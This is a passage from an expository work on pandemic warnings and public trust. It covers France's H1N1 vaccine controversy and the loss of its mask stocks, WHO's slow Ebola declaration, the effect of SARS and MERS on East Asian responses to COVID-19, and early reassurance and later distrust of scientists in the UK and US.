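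This scare's effect on public opinion is among the best measured, because pollsters had asked about vaccination both before and after it. *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination* (2013), by Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues, compares three national telephone surveys, each with more than 8,500 respondents. The proportion with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general was 8.5 percent in 2000, 9.6 percent in 2005 and 38.2 percent in 2010.

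Half of the people with an unfavourable view of vaccination in 2010 specifically mentioned the H1N1 vaccine. The other half made up about 19 percent of the whole sample, twice the share with an unfavourable view in 2005. Distrust therefore seems to have spread beyond the H1N1 vaccine, although some of these people may have had it in mind without naming it. Other events in the five years between the last two surveys could have contributed, but no other explanation fits so large a rise as well.

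The effect faded slowly. *Extension of French vaccination mandates* gives a figure of almost 25 percent for 2016. The committee whose work it describes was deciding whether to keep childhood vaccination compulsory, and it took the surveys as a warning against making the existing vaccines voluntary. Uptake of the ordinary flu vaccine also fell in most at-risk groups in the winter of 2010–11, after a modest peak during the pandemic. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* attributes part of this fall to the controversy.

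These surveys measured trust in vaccines, not in warnings. The two were probably linked in 2009, since the same ministers issued the warning and bought the doses. But the surveys cannot show whether the French became less likely to believe the next warning.

### From two billion masks to a hundred million

Bachelot, health minister from 2007 to 2010, had to answer for the purchases. Both houses of parliament opened inquiries, and she testified to one for three and a half hours in June 2010. An inquiry report that July concluded that drug companies had influenced WHO's recommendations, including the advice to rely so heavily on vaccination. After a complaint from the national audit court, police questioned senior officials from her ministry, but no further action followed.

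Ten years later parliament questioned her again, this time because the country had run out of masks. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020) records the hearing, held on 1 July. When the rapporteur, Éric Ciotti, said she had left office with 1.7 billion masks in stock, she corrected the figure to 2.2 billion, because she had added 500 million at the end of the pandemic.

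The stock may never have reached her figure. According to the senators' data, the health ministry ordered 408 million FFP2 masks in July 2009, but manufacturers delivered them in stages until the end of 2011. Meanwhile officials destroyed about 300 million expired masks, so some of the new masks replaced old ones. By either count, the stock had fallen enormously by the end of 2019, to about 100 million usable masks.

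France's stock of FFP2 masks fell from 700 million in 2010 to 380 million in 2013 and 700,000 in 2016, because the masks expired and nobody replaced them. The surgical masks had no expiry date, and France still had more than 700 million in 2017, but almost all of them became officially unusable in October 2018.

In 2010 Didier Houssin, the director general of health, asked the country's public health council whether to rebuild the stock of FFP2 masks. Hospitals had used few of them during the pandemic, returning all but 48 million of the 180 million that the state distributed. In 2011 the council advised reserving FFP2 masks for people at high risk, mainly health workers, but it clearly recommended keeping some in the national stock. It also suggested passing older masks to hospitals before they expired and buying new ones regularly, but officials did not act on this suggestion for years.

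In January 2012 Houssin's successor proposed pausing purchases until 2014. He gave three reasons: the stock still held about 500 million masks, hospitals had used few in 2009, and the council had narrowed the group who needed them. The minister's office agreed. The next year the government's defence and security secretariat issued guidance that employers were responsible for protecting their staff and should decide whether to store masks. Health officials took this to mean that the state no longer needed FFP2 masks, although the secretariat had not told them to stop buying. They ordered none from 2014 until 2020, and they did not check whether hospitals had built up their own stocks. In February 2020, hospitals in three regions had less than fifteen days' supply.

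France lost its surgical masks because of a change in technical standards. In 2014 a new European standard limited the bacteria that a mask could carry. The ministry decided to test 613 million masks from the mid-2000s, but it did not formally request the tests until 2017, and the Belgian laboratory reported in September 2018. The samples failed, including on filtration and ease of breathing. The following month the new director general, Jérôme Salomon, ordered Santé publique France, the agency in charge of the stock, to destroy all the masks and buy 50 million replacements, and perhaps another 50 million if money was left over.

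This was fewer than the remaining masks due to expire the next year. The agency did not place the order until July 2019. Marisol Touraine, health minister from 2012 to 2017, later pointed out that masks still awaiting destruction filtered almost as well in tests in April 2020 as when they were new.

### Fear of blame and the other explanations

Ciotti asked Bachelot whether the attacks on her had led later governments to do too little. She replied that the mockery and accusations had been so violent and unfair that she could understand if some of her successors had been afraid. She said they had perhaps thought that doing too much was riskier than doing too little.

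Retellings can easily omit Bachelot's "perhaps", but she was guessing about other people's motives and had left politics in 2012. She also found it comic that her own thoroughness was blamed for the country's later carelessness. When asked whether budgets had played a part, she told the members to ask the ministers who came after her.

Houssin supported the idea more firmly. He told the senators that the government had more or less abandoned its pandemic planning for both political and financial reasons. The political reason was the criticism that it had done too much between 2005 and 2009, and so had to stop investing in preparation. Houssin held his post until 2011 and knew the people involved, so his view deserves weight. But he had helped run the response that critics attacked, and he and Bachelot both had an interest in showing that their critics had done harm.

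The members of the Sénat's inquiry mainly blamed other causes. They attributed the shortage directly to Salomon's decision in 2018 and to the failure to replace expired FFP2 masks in the years before. They thought officials had stretched the 2011 and 2013 guidance to serve other aims, especially saving money. Bertrand also blamed budgets and short-term thinking.

Fear of ridicule alone does not explain when France's mask stocks shrank. Officials kept more than 700 million surgical masks for another eight years after 2010. If they had been ashamed of owning masks, they should have let both stocks run down much sooner. Bertrand's office approved the pause in FFP2 purchases in 2012, when he was health minister again, although he had helped to create the stock.

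Documents from 2018 and 2019 show a different kind of fear. In June 2018, before the laboratory had reported, Salomon's department told Santé publique France that it no longer saw a case for a billion masks and wanted a much smaller target. Two months later a group of experts sent the agency a draft report that put the requirement for a pandemic at a billion masks and linked the need for a stock to how many masks manufacturers could guarantee to supply. Salomon objected in February 2019, asking how anyone could understand experts implying that the country should stock a billion masks when the agency did not have them. He also wanted to avoid hasty decisions that could cause difficulties, including over the budget. The head of the agency at first refused to change the report, citing its scientific independence, but then removed the figure for the stock. The published version described the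 billion masks only as a need.

Salomon was therefore worried about the embarrassment of having too few masks, not too many. The emails that the senators quote do not refer to 2009. His department thought it could reserve factory capacity instead of filling warehouses, which might have been sensible if the capacity had existed. When the ministry asked the industry that autumn, one company replied. In an emergency, with twelve weeks' notice, it could make 8.2 million masks a month and promise France 15 percent of them. That would have been about 1.2 million masks a month towards a need of a billion.

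Salomon did not tell the health minister, Agnès Buzyn, what had happened to the stock, and she learned of it only in January 2020. A minister's fear of mockery cannot explain a decision she did not know about, though it could have affected how much attention the subject received.

One link between 2009 and the lost masks is well documented and does not depend on fear. The official who proposed the pause in 2012 cited the small number of FFP2 masks that hospitals had used during the pandemic. But that pandemic was mild, so it was a poor guide to how many masks a severe one would require. A stock that expires every few years also needs new funding each time, which is harder to get after a mild pandemic than after a deadly one. The attacks on Bachelot may have made it harder still. This is plausible but rests on the opinions of two people who had been at the centre of the quarrel.

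Fear of blame can also be used to explain opposite responses. Flynn used it to explain overreaction in 2009, warning that policymakers in a crisis may choose whatever will protect them from accusations. Ford's advisers reasoned the same way in 1976. To show that fear made officials do less, a historian would need evidence of which accusation they feared, and there is very little for France.

### The late declaration on Ebola

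WHO has faced a similar suspicion. In 2014, Ebola, a virus that kills many of the people it infects, spread through West Africa. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, after about 1,000 people diagnosed with the disease had died. Some commentators thought WHO was slow to act because it had been accused of alarmism over H1N1 in 2009.

Internal documents that became public show other reasons for the delay, although the timing fits and the Council of Europe had attacked WHO for this kind of declaration. *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, an Associated Press investigation published by CBS News, found that staff had raised the possibility of an emergency two months before the declaration. Officials worried that it could anger the African countries involved, damage their economies or disrupt the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. A memo of 10 June to the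 director-general, Margaret Chan, warned that those countries might see it as a "hostile act", according to CTV News. A spokeswoman denied that political considerations had played any role and said people had misinterpreted the documents.

A panel of experts that reviewed the response the next year also found that efforts were slow because of "a hope that the crisis could be managed by good diplomacy", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response*. The panel criticised WHO's bureaucratic culture too. The agency was also short of money and had severely cut its staff in Africa in the years before the outbreak, which would have slowed its response regardless of what its leaders remembered of 2009.

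Officials rarely write down that they are afraid of looking foolish, so the earlier criticism could have influenced them even though it does not appear in these documents. Someone who had just lived through the dispute over H1N1 might well have found the diplomatic arguments for waiting more persuasive. But that is conjecture, and the reasons officials recorded at the time were about the reaction of African governments in 2014, not European politicians in 2010.

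## SARS, MERS and how East Asia met COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, China reported 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from the city the same day, while most governments did nothing comparable for weeks. Taiwan had lost people to SARS in 2003, and South Korea, which also moved quickly, had suffered an outbreak of MERS in 2015. Both diseases are similar to COVID-19. In both places, the earlier outbreak seems to have strengthened the response to COVID-19, whereas France had let its masks run out.

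### Two outbreaks that ended quickly

SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. In late February 2003 an infected doctor stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other travellers carried the virus to Singapore, Hanoi and Toronto. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives a final count of 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. Mainland China had 349 of the deaths, Hong Kong 299, Canada 43, Taiwan 37 and Singapore 33. About a fifth of the patients were health workers.

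Without a vaccine, health workers stopped the SARS virus by finding patients early, isolating them and quarantining their contacts. On 5 July 2003 WHO announced that health workers had broken every known chain of transmission. David Heymann, WHO's head of communicable diseases, said in *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) that this had come "just in time", because the outbreak had strained hospitals to their limits.

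MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) kills about a third of the people known to have caught it. In May 2015 a businessman brought the virus to South Korea from the Gulf. Park, Lee and colleagues (2015) found in *The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak* that he visited four medical facilities and had contact with 742 people before doctors isolated him. The outbreak lasted about two months, with 186 cases and 38 deaths. Five patients infected 153 others, many of them in hospitals. The government quarantined 16,993 people, according to the MERS review *Recent Aspects on the Pathogenesis Mechanism, Animal Models and Novel Therapeutic Interventions*.

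People could easily have remembered SARS and MERS as false alarms. Ordinary flu kills far more people every year than either disease did, and South Korea lost an estimated $2.6 billion in tourism over a MERS outbreak that killed 38 people there. Quarantines probably kept the totals low, but low totals can also make an outbreak look as if it was never a serious threat, which is known as the preparedness paradox. *How SARS changed the world in less than six months*, written as the outbreak was ending, concluded that experts' worst fears could come true and that health workers could contain such an outbreak, but people could have remembered only the second lesson.

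In the places that had suffered most, people complained that the authorities had done too little. Taiwan had SARS under control until a lapse in one hospital let it spread into the community. In South Korea, a special committee of the National Assembly held nine hearings on why so many people had caught MERS in hospitals and how the ministries had responded.

### What changed afterwards

The year after SARS, Taiwan set up a national command centre to link central, regional and local health authorities in an epidemic. It used the centre during the 2009 flu pandemic, an avian flu scare in 2013 and a dengue outbreak in 2015, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Airports kept the infrared thermometers they had installed in 2003.

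*Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* explains that during SARS, some infected travellers in Taiwan hid where they had been to avoid quarantine. To address this, officials in 2020 linked the immigration database to the national health insurance records, so a doctor could see a patient's recent travel without relying on the patient's word.

South Korea's main problem in 2015 had been testing. A single government agency ran every MERS test until 30 May, nearly three weeks after the first patient fell ill, according to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*. Officials then brought in local government laboratories, followed by commercial ones and 40 hospitals. Kim (2022) explains in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* that the government responded by adding two clauses to the regulations under its Medical Device Act that let regulators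 approve test kits in an emergency without the usual examination. They first used this power in August 2016, for kits that detected MERS and the Zika virus.

South Korea's budget for infectious diseases also rose from about $59 million to $137 million in the year after MERS and reached $166 million in 2020, according to *COVID-19 Responses of South Korea as Hybrids of Governance Modes*.

In Hong Kong, the lasting change was in everyday behaviour. SARS had killed a far larger share of the population there than anywhere else, and many residents kept wearing masks when they were ill or during the flu season. Lin, Braund and colleagues (2020) report in *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* that people in Taiwan, Japan and several other Asian countries also took up masks after 2003. WHO's table lists no SARS cases in Japan, so local experience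 of the disease cannot fully explain the habit.

### January and February 2020

Taiwan's government assembled a task force within a week of China's report. On 15 January it made it compulsory to report the new disease, and on 20 January it activated the command centre. That day a woman arriving from Wuhan reported a cough and fever at the airport health check. Staff sent her straight to hospital, and she became Taiwan's first confirmed case. At the end of the month the prime minister suspended mask exports.

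Researchers had predicted that Taiwan, because of its close travel links with the mainland, would have the second-highest number of imported cases outside China. By 18 February it had 22 cases, only five of them caught locally. By the end of November it had 679 cases and 7 deaths in a population of about 23 million.

South Korea approved its first COVID-19 test kit on 4 February. Its laboratories could soon run more than 15,000 tests a day, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*, and the country had tested over 35,000 people by 25 February, when the United States had tested 425. South Koreans accepted measures that would have been hard to introduce elsewhere. After MERS, parliament had amended the law so that investigators could trace patients through card payments, phone locations and security cameras. In a survey in early March 2020, 78 percent of respondents agreed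 that the government should relax human rights protections to help contain the virus.

Hong Kong raised its official response level on 4 January, but many residents wanted stronger measures. Most people were wearing masks in the street by late January, months before the government required them. In early February thousands of hospital staff went on strike to demand that the city close its border with the mainland.

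In Taiwan, too, people rushed to buy masks even though officials advised that healthy people did not need them in most places. People can therefore be alert to a hazard without trusting the authorities. Someone who has learned from an outbreak that officials can be slow may take a warning more seriously than the officials do.

### Measuring the "SARS imprint"

These cases may have been chosen because they were successes. Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, looked for the same pattern worldwide. They call the lasting effect of the 2003 outbreak an "imprint", a term from research on how early experiences shape careers and organisations.

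The researchers first compared Google searches in 178 countries and territories between 20 and 31 January 2020, when few places outside China had any cases. Google scores searches for a term from 0 to 100, relative to the place where they are most common. The average score for "coronavirus" was 9. After the researchers allowed for income, population, COVID-19 cases at the time, trade with China and continent, places that had recorded SARS deaths scored about 19 points higher than other places. The average score for "SARS" was under 3, and places with SARS deaths scored about 14 points higher. The effect on searches for "SARS" was weaker in places that had recorded cases but not necessarily deaths.

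The second part covered 142 governments and the strictest versions of six measures, such as closing all schools or workplaces. Ru and colleagues estimated that when confirmed cases grew about 2.7-fold, the chance that a government would close all schools on a given day rose 1.8-fold in countries without SARS deaths and 3.8-fold in countries with them. The other five measures showed the same pattern. In the version that *Management Science* published in 2021, Ru and colleagues add that people in countries with SARS experience complied better with distancing rules.

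The researchers also compared outcomes from 11 March to 11 May 2020. Countries with SARS deaths had 59 percent fewer confirmed cases per million people, and a smaller share of their confirmed cases were fatal. The researchers present this only as suggestive, since the comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups.

The study's biggest weakness is that its result depends on so few countries. Outside mainland China, which the study leaves out, only ten places had a SARS death, and five had only one or two. Ru and colleagues repeated the analysis without Asia to check that the pattern was not simply Asian, and it held. But that leaves Canada, France and South Africa as the only countries with SARS deaths, and France and South Africa had one each. It is hard to believe that a single death in 2003 made the French more alert, especially as their government had since lost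 most of its masks. South Korea had three SARS cases and no deaths, so by this measure it is a country without an imprint, although MERS had reshaped its defences.

The six measures are also an imperfect guide to how vigilant a government was. They leave out Taiwan's first steps, such as checking passengers and quarantining contacts, and a government that contains a virus early may never need to close its workplaces. The published tables show that governments with SARS experience reacted more sharply as cases rose, but they omit the figure needed to tell whether those governments were quicker overall.

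Geography is a rival explanation. *A Hybrid Model for Disease Spread and an Application to the SARS Pandemic* (2010) lists the 17 places with the most travel to and from China and Hong Kong, and 16 of them had SARS cases. People in those places had good reason to search for news from Wuhan in January 2020 whether or not they remembered the 2003 outbreak. Controlling for trade and continent removes some of this effect, but trade is a poor proxy for flights and family ties.

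Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong also have wealthy, capable administrations that might have responded well without experience of SARS. However, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which covers 177 countries, cites earlier analyses in which scores for preparedness and health-system capacity did not predict how countries fared. Those scores may not measure what matters in an emergency, such as whether an agency can make a decision over a weekend.

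*The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested 21 national characteristics together in up to 99 countries. Countries with more SARS cases in 2003 had fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths in 2020, even after the researchers controlled for hospital beds, the legal system and trust in government. SARS experience was the third most important factor in explaining differences in case numbers. But Chang and colleagues say that their results are correlations, and the same analysis links greater happiness to more deaths, which shows how easily such a model can find a link that isn't causal.

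Japan had no SARS cases and no MERS outbreak, yet it did well early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Its confirmed cases initially grew by about 10 percent a day, compared with about 30 percent in several other countries, according to *Calibrated Intervention and Containment of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). At those rates, cases would double in about a week in Japan and in a little over two days in the other countries. Limited testing may have made Japan's growth look slower than it was.

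Both statistical studies are consistent with an effect of SARS. The documents from Taiwan and South Korea make that effect much more credible because they link specific reforms to specific failures. The size of the effect is still unknown.

### Why vigilance lasted in some places

Local deaths seem to affect how well a country prepares for the next outbreak. South Korea is a better comparison than most because it shows how the same country responded to different outbreaks. SARS caused three imported cases there and killed nobody. The government created a crisis division in 2007, but hospitals still failed to recognise MERS in 2015. After 38 people died, the government changed the law, and the revised law was in place when COVID-19 arrived.

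SARS killed 44 people in Toronto (Witek and Schwartz, 2022, *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*), but the deaths did not keep Canada prepared for another outbreak. A commission published a report, *Spring of Fear*, and the government founded a national public health agency. Politicians later transferred control of the agency from its chief doctor to administrators. In 2018 the agency's unit for detecting foreign outbreaks, which had issued about 1,500 warnings in a decade, was told to focus on domestic matters. Officials cut spending on warehouses for emergency supplies by two-thirds, and in 2019 they threw away two million expired masks. Ru and colleagues nonetheless cite Canada as a country that benefited from SARS, because it had fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths than the United States.

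Witek and Schwartz draw on a theory that vigilance starts to fade within a year or two of a disaster and is largely gone after ten, unless something renews it. That timeline fits Canada, where SARS was 17 years in the past, and South Korea, where MERS was only five, but not Taiwan, where SARS was also 17 years in the past. But Taiwan's command centre had dealt with a series of smaller epidemics in the meantime, while Canada's agency had no comparable reason to keep watching for a threat from abroad.

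The failures people saw in their institutions probably influenced the lessons they drew. South Koreans had seen hospitals spread MERS, so the obvious remedy was to act faster. In France, critics had attacked a minister for buying too much, so the obvious remedy was to buy less. Canada shows that accusations of doing too little can also fade, so the type of reform matters too. A clause in a regulation costs almost nothing to keep, unlike a stock of masks, while a new agency lasts only if politicians don't interfere with it.

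Even Taiwan's defences weakened in May 2021, when the virus escaped from a quarantine hotel. Total infections rose from 1,290 to 14,804 by the end of June. Wang and colleagues blame lax isolation, too little testing and a lack of vaccination.

COVID-19 also closely resembled the earlier diseases. It was caused by another coronavirus and came from China, as SARS had, so people who remembered 2003 knew what to fear and what to do about it. The AI risks people are warned about have no such resemblance to SARS or MERS, and neither statistical study tested whether SARS made people quicker to heed warnings about anything other than disease.

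The emergency approval laws show how narrow such lessons can be. The United States had one before South Korea, and both countries used theirs for a COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. But Congress had written the American law after the anthrax letters of 2001, mainly to get drugs and vaccines to people exposed in an attack. Kim thinks this is why the law did so little for mass testing, although the first American test kits were also faulty. South Korea's rule covered medical devices such as test kits but not vaccines, and the country was slower to authorise them.

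## COVID-19: early reassurance and later distrust

SARS killed nobody in Britain or the United States. When another coronavirus appeared at the start of 2020, leaders and commentators in both countries compared it with ordinary flu, or with earlier scares they thought had come to nothing. COVID-19 killed about 1.4 million people in the two countries. Yet within a few years many Americans and some Britons complained that the authorities had done too much.

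### "No reason to panic"

In early January 2020 Matt Hancock, the British health secretary, told the prime minister, Boris Johnson, that he was a bit worried about the new virus in China. Johnson (2023) told the public inquiry in *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* that he understood the concern but "could see no reason to panic". He had written a great deal about BSE as a journalist in the late 1990s. He remembered a government medical officer warning that Britain would need hospices on every corner, but few people falling ill and the livestock industry suffering enormous damage. As mayor of London he had also faced a bird flu scare that he thought was exaggerated.

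Heads of government rarely describe the cry-wolf effect in their own thinking. But Johnson wrote this three and a half years later, for an inquiry into his own conduct, and past false alarms are a more flattering explanation than inattention. He added that he had not dismissed the possibility that the virus was dangerous. His memory of BSE was also selective, because it could have taught him to distrust early reassurance.

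On 6 March the *Guardian* columnist Simon Jenkins listed alarming predictions about BSE, SARS and bird flu that had not come true, and advised readers to be sceptical of the new ones. In the United States, Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who has written widely about risk, argued on 28 February that people were panicking because they ignored how unlikely they were to catch the virus. Most Americans were unlikely to catch it that week. But if cases double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so the risk in February was a poor guide to the risk in April. By the end of March, Sunstein supported costly precautions.

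Much of the evidence that contradicted the early reassurance was public at the time.

| Dates in 2020 | Evidence available | What leaders and officials said |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 January | China had confirmed spread between people and sealed off Wuhan. Doctors reported that six of the first 41 hospital patients had died. | President Donald Trump said the United States had the virus "totally under control". |
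| 30 January | WHO declared an international emergency. | Britain's chief medical officers raised the risk to the public from low to moderate. |
| 10 February | Scientists at Imperial College London estimated that about 1 percent of infected people would die, roughly ten times the rate for seasonal flu. | Trump suggested that the virus might disappear in April as the weather warmed. |
| 25–29 February | Italy had sealed off several northern towns. Nancy Messonnier of the CDC warned Americans to expect severe disruption. | Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist, said people did not yet need to change their daily habits, though that could change. |
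| 3–9 March | Italy locked down the whole country. | Johnson said he had shaken hands with everybody at a hospital. Trump pointed out that flu had killed 37,000 Americans the year before and nothing had shut down. |

The comparison with flu was defensible in early January, when nobody outside China knew how easily the virus spread, but much weaker after the Imperial estimate. In British planners' worst case, the virus would infect 80 percent of the population, which meant more than 500,000 deaths at a death rate of 1 percent. Fauci and two colleagues still wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 28 February that the consequences might resemble those of a severe flu season. They reasoned that doctors were missing many mild cases, so the true death rate could be far below the reported one. That hypothesis was reasonable, but it covered only the more favorable possibilities. On 11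 March Fauci told Congress that the virus was about ten times as lethal as seasonal flu.

Trump knew this by 7 February, when he privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu. In March he told Woodward that he liked to play it down because he did not want to create a panic. British ministers had reassured people about beef partly for the same reason.

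### The "lost month"

Britain's inquiry, led by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, has examined these weeks more thoroughly than any official American review. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". Johnson did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, quotes the inquiry's judgment that he was optimistic the virus "would amount to nothing". Graham Medley, a government scientific adviser, told the inquiry it was clear by February that the virus would overwhelm the health service, according to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*.

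Others besides Johnson responded too slowly. A Reuters investigation from spring 2020, reprinted in Dawn as *UK PM Johnson listened to his scientists about coronavirus*, concluded that his scientific advisers had been slow to sound the alarm. Hallett blamed all four UK governments, which had relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. Johnson gave such an assurance himself at a press conference in early March, saying that plans were in place (BBC News, 2023).

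The UK's pandemic plans were for flu. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, criticised the strategy, which dated from 2011, soon after the mild pandemic of 2009. In 2016 officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and found worrying gaps. They were supposed to fix these gaps by 2018, but by June 2020 had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations, according to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*.

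The UK government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (November 2025) cites modelling which estimates that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July. The estimate depends on how far people would have changed their behaviour anyway, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because a week's delay when cases are doubling every few days multiplies the number of people already infected.

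American authorities have recorded about 1.2 million deaths from COVID-19, and about 230,000 British death certificates mention it. WHO estimated that 14.9 million more people died worldwide in 2020 and 2021 than would have been expected without a pandemic, compared with 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Its estimates of these excess deaths were about 930,000 for the United States and 149,000 for the United Kingdom. The British figure is below the number of certified COVID-19 deaths in those years, partly because flu and some other causes killed fewer people than usual.

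Critics often contrast the death toll with a forecast of 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, which Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College published on 16 March 2020. That forecast was for an epidemic in which nobody took precautions. Both countries had lockdowns and, later, vaccines, so the preparedness paradox applies here, though it did not in 1976. How much of the difference came from laws and how much from people choosing to stay at home remains in dispute.

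### What critics called overreaction

The fullest official statement of the opposite complaint came from the United States, where a Republican-led House subcommittee published a report in December 2024 after a two-year investigation. It condemned lockdowns, long school closures, mask mandates and vaccine mandates. The subcommittee's Democratic members published their own report rejecting many of its conclusions. In 2025 two Princeton political scientists, Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, made a more measured case in their book *In Covid's Wake*. They argued that experts and journalists had shut down reasonable debate, and that before vaccines arrived, states with stricter rules had not had lower death rates. That comparison seriously challenges claims that the rules saved large numbers of lives. But it cannot show that the rules did nothing, because the virus struck some states months before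 others and governors often tightened rules in response to rising deaths.

The British inquiry rejected the claim that the March 2020 lockdown was wrong. All four governments had received "clear and compelling advice" to impose it, and the inquiry concluded that without it the loss of life would have been unacceptable. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) found in its third report that even with the lockdowns the health service "coped, but only just". Johnson still considers the first lockdown essential but admitted that he found the academic literature on whether lockdowns worked "oddly vague and contradictory".

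The inquiry also found that earlier, milder restrictions might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. If so, people who resented the strict rules and people who resented the delay were partly complaining about the same failure.

The case against the authorities is strongest on schools. Closing them in March 2020 was reasonable, because children spread flu efficiently and nobody yet knew whether the same was true of the new virus. But many American districts taught mainly online for much of the following school year, long after much of Europe had reopened schools. In 2022 the national maths scores of thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds had their largest recorded fall, and pupils generally lost more ground where remote teaching had lasted longer. Scores also fell where schools reopened quickly, so closures explain only part of the fall. The British inquiry reported that lockdown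 had left "lasting scars", especially on children, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

Officials damaged their credibility over masks. In February and March 2020, American health authorities discouraged healthy people from wearing them. The surgeon general, Jerome Adams, wrote that masks did not protect the public but that hospitals would run short if people bought them. Many people wondered why nurses needed masks if masks did not work. On 3 April the CDC advised everyone to cover their faces in public. Fauci later acknowledged that worry about shortages had influenced the earlier advice. In September the CDC's director told senators that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine.

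Masks probably helped a little, and more when people wore good ones consistently. In a trial in rural Bangladesh with more than 300,000 participants, researchers promoted masks in randomly chosen villages. Mask wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 percent. A 2023 review of trials by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that promoting masks probably made little or no difference to the spread of respiratory illness. Cochrane's editor then warned that the result was inconclusive and did not show that masks fail.

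*The social amplification and attenuation of COVID-19 risk perception* (Hopfer, Fields and colleagues, 2021) used the social amplification of risk framework (SARF) to study how Americans argued about masks. It classified 7,024 tweets sent between January and July 2020. Tweets about the guidelines peaked when the CDC reversed its advice, while tweets treating masks as a political matter increased steadily. Disputes about whether masks worked made up about a tenth of the tweets and persisted throughout the period. Some tweets amplified concern and others weakened it. The study did not measure whether the reversal itself reduced trust in the CDC.

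Officials also overstated what vaccines could do. The original trials tested whether vaccines prevented illness, not whether vaccinated people could infect others. Early studies were encouraging, and one in March 2021 found about 90 percent fewer infections among vaccinated American workers. That month the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said vaccinated people did not carry the virus, a claim her agency softened within days. In July President Joe Biden told a television audience vaccinated people would not catch COVID-19. By then the Delta variant was infecting many vaccinated people. In one Massachusetts outbreak, about three-quarters of the 469 cases were in fully vaccinated people.

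As with beef in 1990, officials had presented a large reduction in risk as a guarantee. The mistake mattered more because some governments and employers justified compulsory vaccination on the grounds that it protected others. The vaccines still saved many lives. Researchers at Imperial College estimated that they prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist and prominent critic of lockdowns, estimated 2.5 million up to 2024.

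The origin of the virus remains unsettled. In February 2020, 27 scientists wrote in *The Lancet* to condemn "conspiracy theories" that it did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, did not disclose that his organisation had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made. The House subcommittee's majority concluded that it probably escaped from a laboratory, and in January 2025 the CIA also judged this more likely, with low confidence. In June 2025 WHO's expert group judged that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had withheld information. The scientists who dismissed a laboratory origin in 2020 may still prove right, but they had too little evidence at the time to treat the question as closed.

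### Who lost confidence in scientists

Since before the pandemic, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The table shows the percentage with little or no confidence, based on figures in Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*. Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

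| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 13 | 18 | 9 |
| April 2020 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| November 2020 | 15 | 23 | 8 |
| December 2021 | 22 | 36 | 10 |
| September 2022 | 23 | 36 | 10 |
| October 2023 | 27 | 38 | 13 |
| October 2024 | 23 | 34 | 12 |
| October 2025 | 22 | 34 | 10 |

Between April 2020 and October 2025, distrust rose by ten points among all adults, twenty points among Republicans and one point among Democrats, so the lasting fall in Americans' confidence is almost entirely partisan. The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence rose from 43 percent in 2019 to 55 percent in November 2020, then fell back to 44 percent by 2025. Among Republicans, that share fell from 27 to 13 percent.

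Nearly all of the decline in Republicans' confidence in scientists had happened by December 2021. That period included the first lockdowns, the argument over masks, a bitter election and the vaccine mandates, and the surveys cannot separate their effects. Some of the decline may also have come from people who distrusted scientists moving towards the Republicans. In 2025, 65 percent of Republicans still had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists.

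The parties disagree more sharply about how much power scientists should have. Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take an active part in making policy, according to an earlier Pew survey reported in Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). People may believe what a virologist says about a virus and still object to the virologist deciding whether their child's school opens.

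Confidence in scientists fell more generally in Britain. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 70 percent of adults agreed that scientists want to make life better for the average person, down from 82 percent in 2019, according to Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll*. This was the lowest figure since 2005. More in Common's *Britain Talks Trust in Science* (2026) describes social divisions beneath broad trust in science.

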